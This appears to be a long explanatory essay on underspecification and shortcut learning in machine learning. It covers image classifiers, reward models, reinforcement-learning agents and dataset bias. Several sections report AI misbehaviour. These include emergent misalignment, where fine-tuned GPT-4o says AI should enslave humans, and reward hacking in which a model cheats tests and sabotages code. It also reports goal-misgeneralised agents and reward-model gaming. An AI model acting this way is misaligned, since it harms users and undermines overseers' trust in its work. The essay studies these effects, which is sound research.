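Stress tests can reveal differences between models, so a developer can choose the one that does best. But D'Amour and colleagues found that results on different stress tests were often only weakly correlated, so a model chosen for its performance on one kind of input may do poorly on another. Designing useful tests also takes knowledge of the application, such as the fact that a hospital might buy a new camera.

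Comparing two training methods also takes several runs of each. Ginjala and colleagues measured inequality between ethnic groups as the highest error rate divided by the lowest. They estimate that detecting a difference of 0.5 in this ratio would take five seeds per method. For accents, they estimate 94 seeds per method, which they think is more than anyone will train. Both estimates are rough and based on six runs. *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) similarly argues that in medical imaging, variation between seeds raises the amount of evidence needed to claim that one model is better than another.

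### Ensembles

An ensemble combines the outputs of several models, usually by averaging them. Averaging many copies of the two-weight model with random starting weights would give an output near 0 on the input (1, −1). This correctly indicates that the data do not determine the answer, but it does not provide the answer. Copies that started from the same pretrained weights, however, would give the same answer whether or not it was right.

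Both effects appear in real systems. Averaging ResNet-50 models raised accuracy on the ordinary test set and, to some extent, on the stress tests. On pixelated images, however, the average of all 50 models did worse than the best single model. Eisenstein and colleagues combined five reward models to choose between summaries, then used a larger reward model to compare the chosen summaries with those of the original language model.

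| Reward model used to choose the summary | Share of comparisons won |
|---|---|
| A single model, on average | 85.3% |
| Five models with different fine-tuning seeds | 87.3% |
| Five models with different pretraining seeds | 90% |

The best ensemble requires five pretraining runs. *UMM-RM* (2025) lists methods that need less compute, such as giving one shared network several output layers or averaging the weights of several fine-tuned models. Eisenstein and colleagues point out that such methods have varied only the fine-tuning, so they miss the variation in pretraining, which helped most in these experiments.

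Even the ensembles with different pretraining seeds had errors that all their members shared. About 8% of the answers that people had compared were in list format, but after training against an ensemble, the chatbot used lists in roughly half of its answers. In the summarisation task, summaries became twice as long. When the reward measured factual accuracy instead, the summaries became shorter and left out numbers. All the members gave these changes higher scores, so comparing their scores did not reveal the errors.

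### Added constraints

A developer who knows which rule is wrong can exclude it. In the two-weight model, fixing w₂ at 0 leads training to (1, 0), which still fits every example perfectly. D'Amour and colleagues expect that, more generally, if several rules score equally well on the ordinary test set, ruling out the unwanted ones will not lower the score.

In a preliminary example from a hospital, a network that predicts kidney injury had learned to rely on the time of day, partly because staff order routine blood tests in the morning and extra tests for patients who need closer monitoring. Copies trained with different random seeds relied on it to different degrees. Removing the time of day from the inputs did not change the network's performance on the ordinary test set. Other research reduced gender associations in BERT models with little or no loss of accuracy.

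Often nobody knows in advance which alternative rules exist. Teney and colleagues search for them by training several models together, with a penalty that makes the models rely on different features. For each pair of models, the penalty is

cos²(∇f₁(x), ∇f₂(x)),

where the gradient ∇f(x) records how strongly the output reacts to each part of the input x. The penalty is zero when the two gradients are at right angles. In the two-weight example, the gradient is simply (w₁, w₂), so the models (1, 0) and (0, 1) satisfy the constraint and also fit all the data. For images, most directions at right angles to each other correspond to meaningless changes in single pixels. A second penalty therefore keeps the gradients close to the kinds of change that occur in natural images, which the method learns from unlabelled photographs.

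The method found useful features that ordinary training had missed, and some of the resulting models did better on images from new sources. It requires training several models at once, and the developer still has to choose between them. Teney and colleagues say the choice requires outside information, such as an expert's judgement or labelled examples from the new source.

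## Training data that fit both the intended rule and another one

Retraining can show that a dataset fits several rules, but not which of them a particular network follows. If the rules agree on everything the source produces, as the café's Friday and pianist rules did, researchers usually find out by testing the network on inputs the source never produced. They have done this with image classifiers, game-playing agents and language models, and in several cases they also changed the training data to see whether the network would switch to another rule.

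### What counts as a shortcut

In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020), Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues classify rules by the kinds of data they work on. Many rules fail on the training data. Others fit the training data but fail on an ordinary test set. A shortcut works on both but, unlike the intended rule, fails on data that differ systematically from the training data.

The smallest example in "Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks" is a fully connected network trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, stars are always at the top right or bottom left, and moons are smaller and always at the top left or bottom right. The network could therefore use shape, location or the number of white pixels, and a test set with the same patterns cannot show which one it uses. The trained network did well on new pictures with the same layout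 but did no better than chance once location no longer predicted the shape, so it had learned to use location. A convolutional network's design would have prevented this particular shortcut.

Shape is the right answer because people intend it, not because of anything in the pictures. Teney and colleagues point out that for other tasks, such as recognising traffic signs or outlining regions in medical images, it would be sensible to put colour or texture before shape.

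Once a network has found one cue that works, training does little to teach it another. In a simple two-class model with the loss −ln p, where p is the probability the model gives to the right label, the slope of the loss with respect to the weight on a cue x has size (1 − p)·|x|. When p is 0.5, the slope is half of |x|. If a shortcut has already raised p to 0.99, the slope is a hundredth of |x|, so each training step changes the weight on the intended cue only a fiftieth as much.

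A network does not always pick up the clearest cue first. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues also trained a ResNet-18 on images with two perfectly predictive patterns, one twice as strong as the other. For many pairs of patterns, the network used only one. Signal strength alone did not determine which, because the network's built-in sensitivity to each pattern also mattered, as it had in their experiment with a fourth channel.

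### Ink on the skin

Doctors sometimes mark a suspicious mole with violet ink before surgery. *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance* (2019) tested whether this ink affected a melanoma classifier trained on more than 120,000 images and approved as a medical device in Europe. The researchers photographed 130 moles with and without ink, and also cropped the marked photographs to remove the ink. The counts below follow from the percentages they report.

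| Photographs | Melanomas detected, out of 23 | Harmless moles classified as melanoma, out of 107 |
|---|---|---|
| Without ink | 22 | 17 |
| With ink | 23 | 58 |
| Cropped | 23 | 3 |

The moles were the same in every row, so the 41 extra false alarms in the second row are good evidence that the ink influenced the classifier. Why it did so is less certain, but the paper suggests that ink may have been more common in the training images of melanomas. The cropped images gave far fewer false alarms than the images that never had ink, so something else around the mole, or the mole's size in the picture, may have caused false alarms too.

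If the paper's suggestion is right, another 120,000 images from the same clinics would contain the same association, and so would an ordinary test set. Photographs of harmless moles with ink on them would be more useful.

### Texture and shape

In ordinary photographs, an object's shape and texture nearly always indicate the same label. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, separated the two with style transfer, which redraws one picture with the surface patterns of another. One image has the outline of a cat and the skin of an elephant. They made 1,280 such images and had people and four convolutional networks trained on ImageNet sort them into 16 categories.

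The team counted only the answers that matched one of the two cues. People chose the shape in 95.9% of these cases. ResNet-50 did so in 22.1%, and the other three networks ranged from 17.2% to 42.9%.

One reason may be that texture is enough to classify ImageNet photographs. The team used a modified ResNet-50 that processes only 9-by-9-pixel patches and cannot relate distant patches, so it cannot recognise an overall shape. It still had the right label among its top five predictions for 70.0% of ImageNet photographs. The team then made texture useless for classification by redrawing every ImageNet photograph in the style of a randomly chosen painting. The table gives top-five accuracy.

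| Network | Training images | Tested on ImageNet | Tested on redrawn images |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 92.9% | 16.4% |
| ResNet-50 | Redrawn | 82.6% | 79.0% |
| 9-pixel network | ImageNet | 70.0% | 1.4% |
| 9-pixel network | Redrawn | 10.9% | 10.0% |

The ResNet-50 trained on the redrawn images classified by shape 81% of the time when the cues conflicted, up from 22%, with the same architecture and number of training images. It was also more accurate under almost every kind of image distortion the team tried.

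The network trained only on the redrawn images got 60.2% of ordinary photographs right with its first guess, compared with 76.1% for the standard network. It was also more sensitive to blur, perhaps because paintings add fine detail that a network can rely on. A network trained on both kinds of image and then fine-tuned on ImageNet got 76.7% right.

### A dispute about the texture test

In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) question whether the conflicting images measure what they seem to. They object that style transfer also spreads the texture over the background, which strengthens the texture cue, and that it carries over colours and bits of outline. People answered by clicking on icons that showed silhouettes, which may have steered them towards shape.

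Researchers have proposed removing one cue at a time from images and measuring how much accuracy a network keeps. To disturb the overall shape, they cut each image into a 3 by 3 grid and shuffled the squares. Shuffling a 6 by 6 grid also broke up local shapes, such as an ear or a wheel. To reduce texture, they applied a smoothing filter that preserves edges. A ResNet-50 with basic training kept 83% of its original accuracy when they disturbed the overall shape, 80% when they reduced texture, and only 28% when they broke up local shapes. People kept 76% in this last condition.

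Burgert and colleagues conclude that such networks rely mainly on local shape, but their comparison is uneven. By their own measures, the finer shuffle removed more than 80% of the shape signal, while the smoothing filter removed only about half of the texture signal. Shuffling also creates dozens of artificial edges that were not in the training images, so part of the drop in performance may come from the images being unfamiliar rather than from the missing shapes.

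Burgert and colleagues found that a ResNet-50 trained with a modern recipe kept 62% of its accuracy when they broke up local shapes, compared with 28% for the same architecture with basic training. They suggest that longer training, stronger regularisation and better data augmentation may lead networks to use more kinds of evidence. They also found that medical networks depend more on colour, and networks for satellite images more on texture.

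Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, criticise the original test on other grounds. Many of the conflicting images are hard to recognise, which the 2018 paper had acknowledged. When people had to name the texture, their agreement was only 0.29 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. The usual score also doesn't show how often a network recognises either the shape or the texture. A network that identifies the shape in 8% of images and the texture in 2% gets the same score as one that identifies them in 80% and 20%.

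The measured preference for shape over texture depends heavily on the scoring method. Kim and colleagues averaged results over many convolutional networks. When the networks could use all their labels, their predictions matched the shape in 4% of images and the texture in 21%. With a restricted set of labels, the figures were 20% and 30%. Based on these averages, shape would account for 16% of the matching answers under the first method and 40% under the second, for the same images and networks.

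The 22% figure is no longer a reliable measure of how much ResNet-50 uses shape. But the critics do not show that ResNet-50 recognizes objects as people do. All three groups have evidence that standard networks depend heavily on small-scale detail, and the success of the 9-pixel network does not depend on style transfer. Much of the remaining disagreement is about which small-scale details to call texture. The criticisms also do not overturn the finding that the same architecture can learn a different rule from different training images.

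### Does a larger dataset remove shortcuts?

In 2020, Geirhos and colleagues doubted that a big enough dataset would contain an exception to every shortcut, because large datasets contain systematic biases too. Soon afterwards, OpenAI's CLIP seemed to be a counterexample. It learned by matching 400 million web images to their captions, and it lost much less accuracy than earlier models when the test images changed.

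Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, tried to find out why. They had to separate robustness from plain accuracy, since a more accurate model usually does better on unfamiliar images as well. They therefore used a measure called effective robustness,

ρ(f) = A₂(f) − β(A₁(f)),

where A₁ is a model's accuracy on the ordinary ImageNet test set, A₂ its accuracy on the changed images, and β the accuracy on the changed images that one would expect from a typical ImageNet model with the same A₁. For example, most ImageNet models lose about 12 points on ImageNetV2, a newer test set collected in nearly the same way. CLIP loses 6. If both start at 75%, CLIP scores 69% where one would expect 63%, so its effective robustness is 6 points.

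CLIP differed from earlier models in several ways at once, and the team tested these separately:

- Dataset size: earlier studies had trained models on random subsets of a dataset. Their accuracy changed, but their effective robustness did not.
- Captions in training: the team recovered the original Flickr text for 463,622 ImageNet images. A model trained on these images with captions was no more robust than one trained on the same images with class labels.
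- Wording at test time: CLIP classifies an image by comparing it with phrases such as "a photo of a dog". Changing these phrases improved effective robustness only when it reduced accuracy.
- Training by matching pairs: other methods that learn by matching pairs brought little or no effective robustness when the team trained them on ImageNet.

The remaining candidate was the choice of images. The team trained a network on about 15 million Flickr images without any text, then fine-tuned it on the 11% whose captions named exactly one ImageNet class. The resulting model scored 35.7% on ImageNet and was about as robust as a CLIP model trained on the full captions, which scored 37.9%.

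Fang and colleagues conclude that CLIP is robust because its training images were more diverse. Their experiments support the claim that the source of the images matters far more than their number. Diversity is a plausible explanation, but they did not vary it while holding everything else fixed, and Flickr differs from ImageNet in other ways too. The speech experiment by Ginjala and colleagues left a similar question open.

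#### How many examples a concept needs

The web is varied, but unevenly so. Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, counted how often 4,029 concepts appeared in five collections of captioned images, then compared the counts with the performance of 34 models that classify, retrieve or generate images. On average, performance rose in a straight line with the logarithm of the count,

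performance ≈ a + b·log₁₀(n),

where n is the number of training images that show the concept and mention it in the caption. If going from 100 to 1,000 images adds ten percentage points, the next ten points take 9,000 more images and the ten after that take 90,000.

The pattern remained after the team removed the 50 million images most similar to the test sets from a collection of 200 million, which suggests that near-copies of test images in the training set don't explain it. It also appeared in an experiment with entirely synthetic data. Rare concepts may still be harder to recognize for other reasons. For example, telling two aircraft models apart is harder than telling a cat from a car. The straight-line trend also can't continue indefinitely, because accuracy can't exceed 100%.

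Most concepts were rare in each of the five collections, and the rare concepts were largely the same, even though different groups had gathered and filtered the data. Another crawl of the web is therefore likely to contain few examples of those concepts too. Udandarao and colleagues call for developers to rebalance the concepts.

The same arithmetic probably applies to the exceptions that expose a shortcut, although the study did not test this. A crawl ten times as large brings in ten times as many images of both pigeons in city streets and birds in trees. A developer who knows that backgrounds are a problem can instead collect only the pigeon images.

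### Agents that reach the wrong place

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent takes actions in an environment and receives a number, the reward, meant to measure how well it is doing. Training makes actions that led to high rewards more likely. Sometimes the reward measures something other than what the developers wanted, which is a problem of kind 3. For example, Geirhos and colleagues mention a program that avoided losing at Tetris by pausing the game.

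An agent can also learn the wrong rule from a correct reward. Langosco, Koch and colleagues demonstrated this in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) with CoinRun, a video game in which the player runs and jumps past obstacles to collect a coin. A program generates the levels, so an agent can train on many different ones, but the coin is always at the far right end. "Get the coin" and "go to the end of the level" therefore earn the same reward, however many levels the program generates.

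When the researchers moved the coin elsewhere, the trained agent usually ignored it and ran to the end. It still avoided monsters and jumped over pits, so it had learned the skills the game requires but headed for the wrong place. The paper calls this goal misgeneralisation. It can be more troublesome than ordinary incompetence, since a capable agent can get a long way towards the wrong outcome.

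The researchers then retrained the agent with the coin in a random position in a few percent of the levels. This was enough to make it collect the coin much more often.

The two-weight model shows how so few examples can matter. Suppose that the feature x₂ always equals the label, as the coin always marks the reward. The feature x₁ equals the label too, except in a fraction η of the examples, where it has the opposite sign. The average loss is then

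(1 − η)(w₁ + w₂ − 1)² + η(w₂ − w₁ − 1)².

Gradient descent moves the sum w₁ + w₂ towards 1 at a speed proportional to 1 − η, and the difference w₂ − w₁ towards 1 at a speed proportional to η. The difference determines what the model does when the features disagree. Training never changes the difference if η is zero, and corrects it 49 times more slowly than the sum if η is 2%. Adding examples in which the features agree makes η smaller, so each training step corrects the difference less.

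The model explains why the agent can look fully trained long before the rare levels have had their effect. But real agents are not linear, and the model does not predict how many levels CoinRun needs.

The same paper also describes a game in which the agent needed keys to open chests, and only the chests gave a reward. Keys were scarce in training, so collecting every key was a good policy. When there were plenty of keys and few chests, the agent kept collecting keys it could not use.

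"Goal" may not be the right word. The experiments show only where an agent goes, and in CoinRun a habit of moving right would look the same as a preference for the end of the level. The distinction makes little practical difference in a game, but it matters for predicting what the agent would do in a level that runs from right to left.

Roboticists have long used a version of the remedy. Robots often train in a simulation, where they learn details that the real world lacks, so developers vary the simulation's colours, sizes, textures and lighting. Geirhos and colleagues say this helps a great deal.

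### Insecure code and unrelated conversations

Language models take the same kind of shortcuts as image classifiers. Geirhos and colleagues describe a dataset in which BERT had to choose the statement that completes an argument. BERT did well partly by relying on words such as "not", and its performance fell to chance when researchers removed these cues. Newer models have learned unintended rules that apply to far more situations than the training data cover.

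In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding exchanges. In each, a user asks for help and receives code with an undisclosed security flaw. When asked about other subjects, the fine-tuned model sometimes wrote that AI should enslave humans, or gave dangerous advice to people with everyday problems. About 20% of its answers to a set of selected questions were harmful in this way, whereas the original model gave no such answers.

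At least two rules fit the 6,000 exchanges: writing insecure code when someone asks for code, and acting against the user's interests in general. Every example is about code, so the data doesn't separate the two.

The control experiments are the strongest part of the paper. Fine-tuning on secure code did not produce harmful answers, so fine-tuning on code was not enough to cause them. In another version, the training answers contained the same flawed code, but the user had asked for it for a computer security class. The model trained on this version gave almost no harmful answers elsewhere. The flawed code alone therefore cannot explain the effect, and what the conversation implies about the answer also seems to matter.

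#### Why the broad rule wins

Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy*, propose that the broad rule is easier to learn. They fine-tuned an open model to give bad medical advice, and it became harmful on other subjects too. To get a model that gave bad advice only about medicine, they had to add a penalty for changing its answers on other subjects. With weight changes of the same size, the broad solution reached a lower training loss than the narrow one, and adding noise to the weights degraded it less.

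The broad rule would then come from a soft bias that the model acquired in pretraining. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang et al., OpenAI, 2025) reports a finding that fits this account. It describes a pattern of internal activity that is strong when the model reads the words of morally questionable characters. Fine-tuning on bad answers increased this activity. Artificially strengthening the pattern made the original model's answers more harmful, and suppressing it in the fine-tuned model made that model's answers less harmful. Plausibly, the model already had a compact way to represent such characters, and strengthening it took less change than learning an exception for code or medicine would have.

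*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) offers a competing explanation, that fine-tuning on insecure code erodes the internal structures behind the model's earlier safety training. Erosion may well contribute, but it has trouble explaining the control experiments on its own. Flawed code for a security class should wear away the safety training about as much as flawed code without a stated reason, and it did not. Betley and colleagues also trained a model that gave harmful answers only when the prompt contained a particular trigger and behaved normally otherwise, so its safety training was still there.

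Other objections concern the size of the effect. GPT-4o gave mostly ordinary answers even to questions chosen to reveal the effect, and the open models in the original study showed it much less. Another language model graded the answers, so some grades may be wrong. A model that gives harmful answers a fifth of the time has not adopted one consistent rule, so "the broad rule" is a simplification.

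As with the simplicity bias, the claim about what is "easier" is meaningful only if researchers say in advance how they will measure ease. Loss for a given change in the weights is a reasonable measure, but it depends on the model and the fine-tuning method, and researchers would have to show that it predicts the outcome on new datasets.

#### Changing the prompt instead of the answers

If a model learns the broad rule because it is a simple way to fit the training answers, a developer could change the prompts so that a simpler rule fits. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) added an instruction to the training prompts that asked for the unwanted behaviour, such as writing insecure code, and left the answers unchanged. When they later used the model without the instruction, it showed much less of the behaviour than a model trained without the instruction.

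With the instruction added, the data also fit the rule "do what the prompt asks". A model that has already learned to follow instructions needs little change to fit such examples, so training does less to change its general behaviour. The version with the security class probably worked the same way.

Anthropic reported a similar result from reinforcement learning. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) trained a model on programming tasks where it could pass the tests by cheating. As it learned to cheat, it also began to behave badly in unrelated evaluations, and in some cases it sabotaged code. When the researchers told the model in the training prompt that cheating was acceptable in this setting, it still cheated, but the bad behaviour spread far less.

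The method leaves the narrow behaviour in the model, where any prompt that resembles the training instruction can trigger it. It also requires the developer to know what is wrong with the training data, and a developer who knows that 6,000 answers contain insecure code could usually remove them. The method is more useful when, as in the programming tasks, developers suspect that cheating is possible but cannot find every instance.

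### Someone has to know which rules to separate

A few well-chosen examples changed the outcome in several of these experiments, as a few dozen sentences did in Warstadt and colleagues' tests of grammar. In most of the examples that worked, the intended cue and the rival cue pointed to different answers, and the people who made these examples had already identified the rival.

Teney and colleagues list three kinds of data that can do this. The first is counterfactual pairs, which differ in a single feature, like the photographs of one mole with and without ink, but someone has to suspect the ink before making such a pair. The second is data from several environments, such as different hospitals, where a cue that works in one may fail in another. The third is data whose source changes over time, as when the café's pianist moved to Thursdays. Differences between places or periods can expose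 shortcuts that nobody has listed, and this kind of variety may be what made CLIP robust.

Pooling data from several sources can also create a shortcut. Geirhos and colleagues describe a network that was trained to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays from several hospitals and did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for example from a metal token visible on the scan, which helped it predict pneumonia because rates differed between hospitals.

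Suppose that 30% of scans at one hospital show pneumonia and 2% at another, and that each hospital supplies half of the data. Within either hospital, the token doesn't help predict who is ill. In the pooled data it does, because 15 of every 16 cases come from the first hospital. Mixing the scans therefore doesn't remove the cue. A developer can remove it by balancing the share of cases at each hospital, or can keep the sources apart and test the network on a hospital it has not seen.

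Ruling out one unintended rule may leave another that still fits the data. Placing the stars and moons at random stops the network from using location, but it can still count white pixels. A large moon in a corner where stars usually appear would contradict both rules, but only someone who had considered both size and location would think to draw one.

Animal psychologists have had the same problem. In one experiment that Geirhos and colleagues recount, rats seemed to navigate a maze by telling apart subtle shades of colour, which was surprising because rats see colour poorly. They were actually using the smell of the paint. More trials in the same maze would have kept supporting the wrong conclusion, and the researchers discovered the mistake only when they controlled for smell.

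## Social data: inherited associations, stand-in targets and unrepresentative samples

The researchers who studied the rats could change the maze to find out which cue the animals were using. People who train models on social data usually can't do this, because they work with web pages, medical bills and survey answers that already exist. Hullman, Kapoor and colleagues (2022) argue in *The worst of both worlds* that people who train models on such data therefore have to ask how it arose, however large the dataset is.

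The paper compares errors in machine learning with errors in psychology. A psychologist who wants to explain behaviour needs some idea of the process that produced the observations. Hullman and colleagues think shortcuts and underspecification show that machine learning needs this too, even though its aim is only to predict. Testing a model's predictions on held-out examples doesn't remove the need, because those examples share whatever the training records omit or distort.

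One of their examples is a model that learns to recognise successful applicants from records in which bias made women less likely to be admitted. The model that best predicts the held-out decisions will tend to rate men higher too. A psychologist could report this pattern as a finding about past admissions, but an institution that uses the model to choose new applicants will tend to repeat the bias.

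Predictive accuracy is sometimes enough. An email provider that wants to predict which messages its users will mark as spam has labels very close to that target, from the same people it will serve next week. In lending, medicine and policing, the labels often measure something other than what the developer wants to predict, and the people in the records often differ from those the system will be used on.

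### How a model takes over an association

Suppose that 70% of the captioned photographs of nurses in a dataset show women, and that a model has to give the probability p that a nurse in a new photograph is a woman. Its average loss is

−0.7·ln p − 0.3·ln(1 − p),

which is lowest at p = 0.7. More photographs from the same source bring the model closer to 0.7, whatever anyone thinks of that figure. A model with a permissive hypothesis space can learn a great many associations of this kind, and training favours each one that lowers the loss.

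A program that always picks the more likely answer would then show a woman every time, which exaggerates the pattern in the data. *Understanding the Origins of Bias in Word Embeddings* (2018) cites earlier research in which image models had a stronger gender bias than their training data.

Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan showed in 2017 that programs pick up social associations from ordinary text. They studied word embeddings, the lists of numbers that a program learns for each word from the words that occur near it. The cosine of the angle between two lists measures how closely a program associates the two words. For a word w, the team calculated

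s(w) = average cos(w, a) − average cos(w, b),

where a runs over pleasant words and b over unpleasant ones. Flowers scored higher than insects, and names common among white Americans scored higher than names common among Black Americans. People show the same associations in the Implicit Association Test, which measures how quickly they sort words into categories.

The embeddings came from a corpus of 840 billion words, according to *Attesting Biases and Discrimination using Language Semantics* (2019). When the team replaced the pleasant and unpleasant words with female and male ones, the occupations' scores correlated at about 0.9 with the percentage of women in each.

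An embedding that links nurses with women describes the job market fairly well, but an employer who used it to rank applicants would put male nurses at a disadvantage. A larger corpus might improve the description without making the ranking fairer.

### From captions to image models

*Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues, 2025) compared all of LAION-400M, a public training set of about 400 million captioned images from the web, with models trained on similar data. A program found the people in the images, and classifiers labelled the perceived gender and ethnicity of about 200 million of them.

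The team searched the captions for 63 crime-related words and compared the people in the matching images with the people in the whole collection.

| Perceived group | Change in its share when the caption contains a crime word |
|---|---|
| Men | +57% |
| Middle Eastern | +206% |
| Black | +51% |
| Southeast Asian | +20% |
| Latino | +19% |
| South Asian | +13% |
| White | −22% |
| East Asian | −22% |

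Girrbach and colleagues measured how much of the data's gender bias reaches a model, using more than 2,000 words for kinds of people, such as "sailor". For each word, they calculated how often images with that word in the caption showed women rather than men. They then had Stable Diffusion, which generates images from text, produce pictures of each kind of person, and counted the women in them.

The two percentages had a correlation of 0.80, so a straight line accounts for 0.80², or 64%, of the variation between words. For CLIP, this share was between 57% and 71%, depending on the test photographs. This is strong evidence that simple counts in the data predict much of a model's gender bias.

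This evidence is weaker about the cause, because nobody retrained a model on altered data. Also, the Stable Diffusion models were trained on a related collection, LAION-5B, rather than on LAION-400M. The team could not reach a conclusion about ethnicity, because too few of the words appeared with images of people who were not white. The ethnicity labels are also uncertain. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, the classifier's agreement with human annotators was 0.64, and the annotators' agreement with each other was 0.65.

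### What changed as the collection grew

LAION later released LAION-2B-en, with about two billion images and English captions. Birhane, Prabhu and colleagues (2023), in *Into the LAION's Den*, ran a hate-speech detector on samples of captions from both collections. It flagged 0.298% of the sampled captions from the smaller collection and 0.344% of those from the larger one, a rise of about 15%. The paper reports a rise of 12%, measured from the top of the smaller collection's uncertainty range to the bottom of the larger one's.

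A larger random sample from the same source would contain more hateful captions but not a higher percentage, so size alone can't explain the rise. Birhane and colleagues suggest two causes. LAION kept an image only if a CLIP model rated it similar enough to its caption, and it had lowered the threshold from 0.30 to 0.28. It may also have drawn on lower-quality parts of the web. In practice these causes are hard to separate from size, because a developer who wants five times as many images often has to accept worse ones.

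The audit also tested a common remedy, which is to remove images that a classifier flags as unsafe. About 6% of the captions on those images were hateful, compared with 0.24% of the captions on the remaining images. The filter helped, but it missed hateful captions attached to inoffensive pictures. Birhane and colleagues recommend filtering the text as well as the images.

#### Effects on the trained models

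Birhane, Dehdashtian and colleagues (2024), in *The Dark Side of Dataset Scaling*, examined 14 CLIP models trained on one collection or the other. They showed each model portraits of 597 volunteers, all with neutral expressions and the same grey T-shirt, and had it divide a probability of 1 among eight labels for each portrait. The labels included "human being", "criminal" and the names of three apes.

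With more data, the models became less likely to label people as apes. The effect on the "criminal" label depended on the size of the model, and the table shows how the probability of this label changed between the smaller and the larger collection.

| Portraits | Larger models | Smaller models |
|---|---|---|
| Black men | +65% | −20% |
| Latino men | +69% | −47% |

In these figures, more data did not reliably remove the association. They are weaker evidence that more data makes it worse in large models. All the larger models had the same architecture and only one was trained on the two-billion collection, so another random seed might have given a different result. Because the eight probabilities add up to 1, any decrease in the total probability of the ape labels must also increase the total for the other labels.

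Two other studies suggest that bigger collections can bring more bias. Girrbach and colleagues cite a 2025 audit by Al Sahili, Patras and Purver, which found stronger gender and racial skews in models trained on the larger collection, and take this to mean that the contents of a dataset matter more than its size. *Dataset Scale and Societal Consistency Mediate Facial Impression Bias in Vision-Language AI* (Wolfe, Dangol and colleagues, 2024) found that the larger a model's training set, the more closely the structure of the judgements it made from faces resembled that of people's judgements. One would expect this if subtle associations, like rare skills, take more examples to learn.

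Filtering can make some errors very rare while others remain common. *DataComp* (2023), a project that compares ways of selecting web images, reports that its best models gave at most a 0.1% probability that a human face was non-human, in every demographic group. But on one set of portraits, the models trained on filtered data labelled 20.7% of Black men, 19.3% of East Asian men and 17% of Southeast Asian men as women. Those models had learned from images with blurred faces, which may explain some of these mistakes.

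### Dialect prejudice in language models

*Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, 2024) tests for an association that is harder to notice. African American English is a dialect with its own grammar, in which one might write "I be so happy when I wake up" where standard American English has "I am so happy when I wake up".

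The team collected 2,019 tweets in the dialect, with standard English versions, and a second set of tweets whose meanings did not match. They inserted each tweet into prompts such as "A person who says '…' tends to be" and compared the probabilities of next words such as "lazy" and "intelligent". The prompts never mentioned race. They tested 12 models, ranging from several versions of GPT-2 to GPT-4.

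The models associated the dialect with words such as "dirty", "rude" and "ignorant". These associations were more negative than any that psychologists had recorded in surveys of Americans' views of African Americans, and were closest to those from a 1933 survey. When asked directly about African Americans, GPT-4 associated them most strongly with "passionate", "intelligent" and "ambitious".

The dialect also affected decisions. In hypothetical trials where a tweet was the only evidence, the models convicted 68.7% of defendants who used the dialect and 62.1% of those who used standard English. When the prompt said that the defendant had committed murder, the models chose a death sentence over a life sentence in 27.7% of cases with the dialect and 22.8% with standard English. These differences show that a model's decisions can depend on grammar alone, but the percentages do not estimate real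 harm because no court decides cases this way.

The team tested other dialects and other departures from standard English, and concluded that a general bias in the models against unusual spelling or grammar does not adequately explain the results.

#### Larger models and human feedback

Larger models predicted text in the dialect better than smaller models did, and their statements about African Americans were less prejudiced, but their hidden prejudice against speakers of the dialect was stronger.

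Hofmann and colleagues then compared GPT-3 with GPT-3.5, which OpenAI had further trained on human feedback. They rated the words that each model associated most strongly with African Americans on a scale from −2 (very negative) to 2 (very positive).

| Model | When the prompt names African Americans | When the prompt only uses the dialect |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | −0.22 | −1.15 |
| GPT-3.5 | 1.05 | −1.03 |

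The first column improved greatly, while the change in the second could easily be chance (p = 0.6). Hofmann and colleagues say that feedback training teaches models to mask their racism, but a simpler description also fits. People who rate a chatbot's answers can object to an openly racist one, but they rarely see two answers that differ only because of the user's dialect, so the training data contain little that would correct prejudice based on dialect. They also say that models trained with feedback have stronger hidden prejudice, but this direct comparison found no significant difference.

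The paper traces the gap partly to what developers know to look for. They remove openly racist text from the training data but not the mocking imitations of the dialect that are common on the web. Shortcuts raised the same problem, because a developer had to know about a rival cue to collect examples against it. The newest model in the study dates from 2023, so current models may behave differently, but a test that names the group would not show whether they do.

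### Predicting cost instead of illness

The associations in these studies are part of what the data describe. In other cases, the label measures the wrong thing, as the café's sales did when the shelf was empty.

In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied a commercial program that American health systems use to choose patients for extra help with complex health needs. The program affected millions of patients, giving each a risk score by predicting how much their care would cost.

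Sicker patients usually cost more to treat, so cost seems a reasonable substitute for need. But Black patients had less access to care and therefore cost less than equally sick white patients. As a result, Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same risk score. Testing the program's accuracy would not have revealed this, because Black and white patients with the same score later had similar costs. Training on ten times as much billing data would have improved the cost predictions without removing this difference in health.

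The researchers estimated the size of the effect by simulating a fairer selection. They replaced healthier white patients above the threshold for extra help with sicker Black patients below it, until the two groups were equally sick at the threshold. The share of Black patients among those selected rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

They also trained new models on the same patients, records and inputs, but with different labels. When the label was total cost, 14% of the patients in the highest-risk group were Black, compared with 27% when the label was the number of active chronic conditions.

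According to Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias*, the manufacturer confirmed the problem on its own data from more than 3.5 million patients. It then worked with the researchers on a label that combined predicted cost with predicted chronic conditions, which reduced the bias by more than 80% on one measure.

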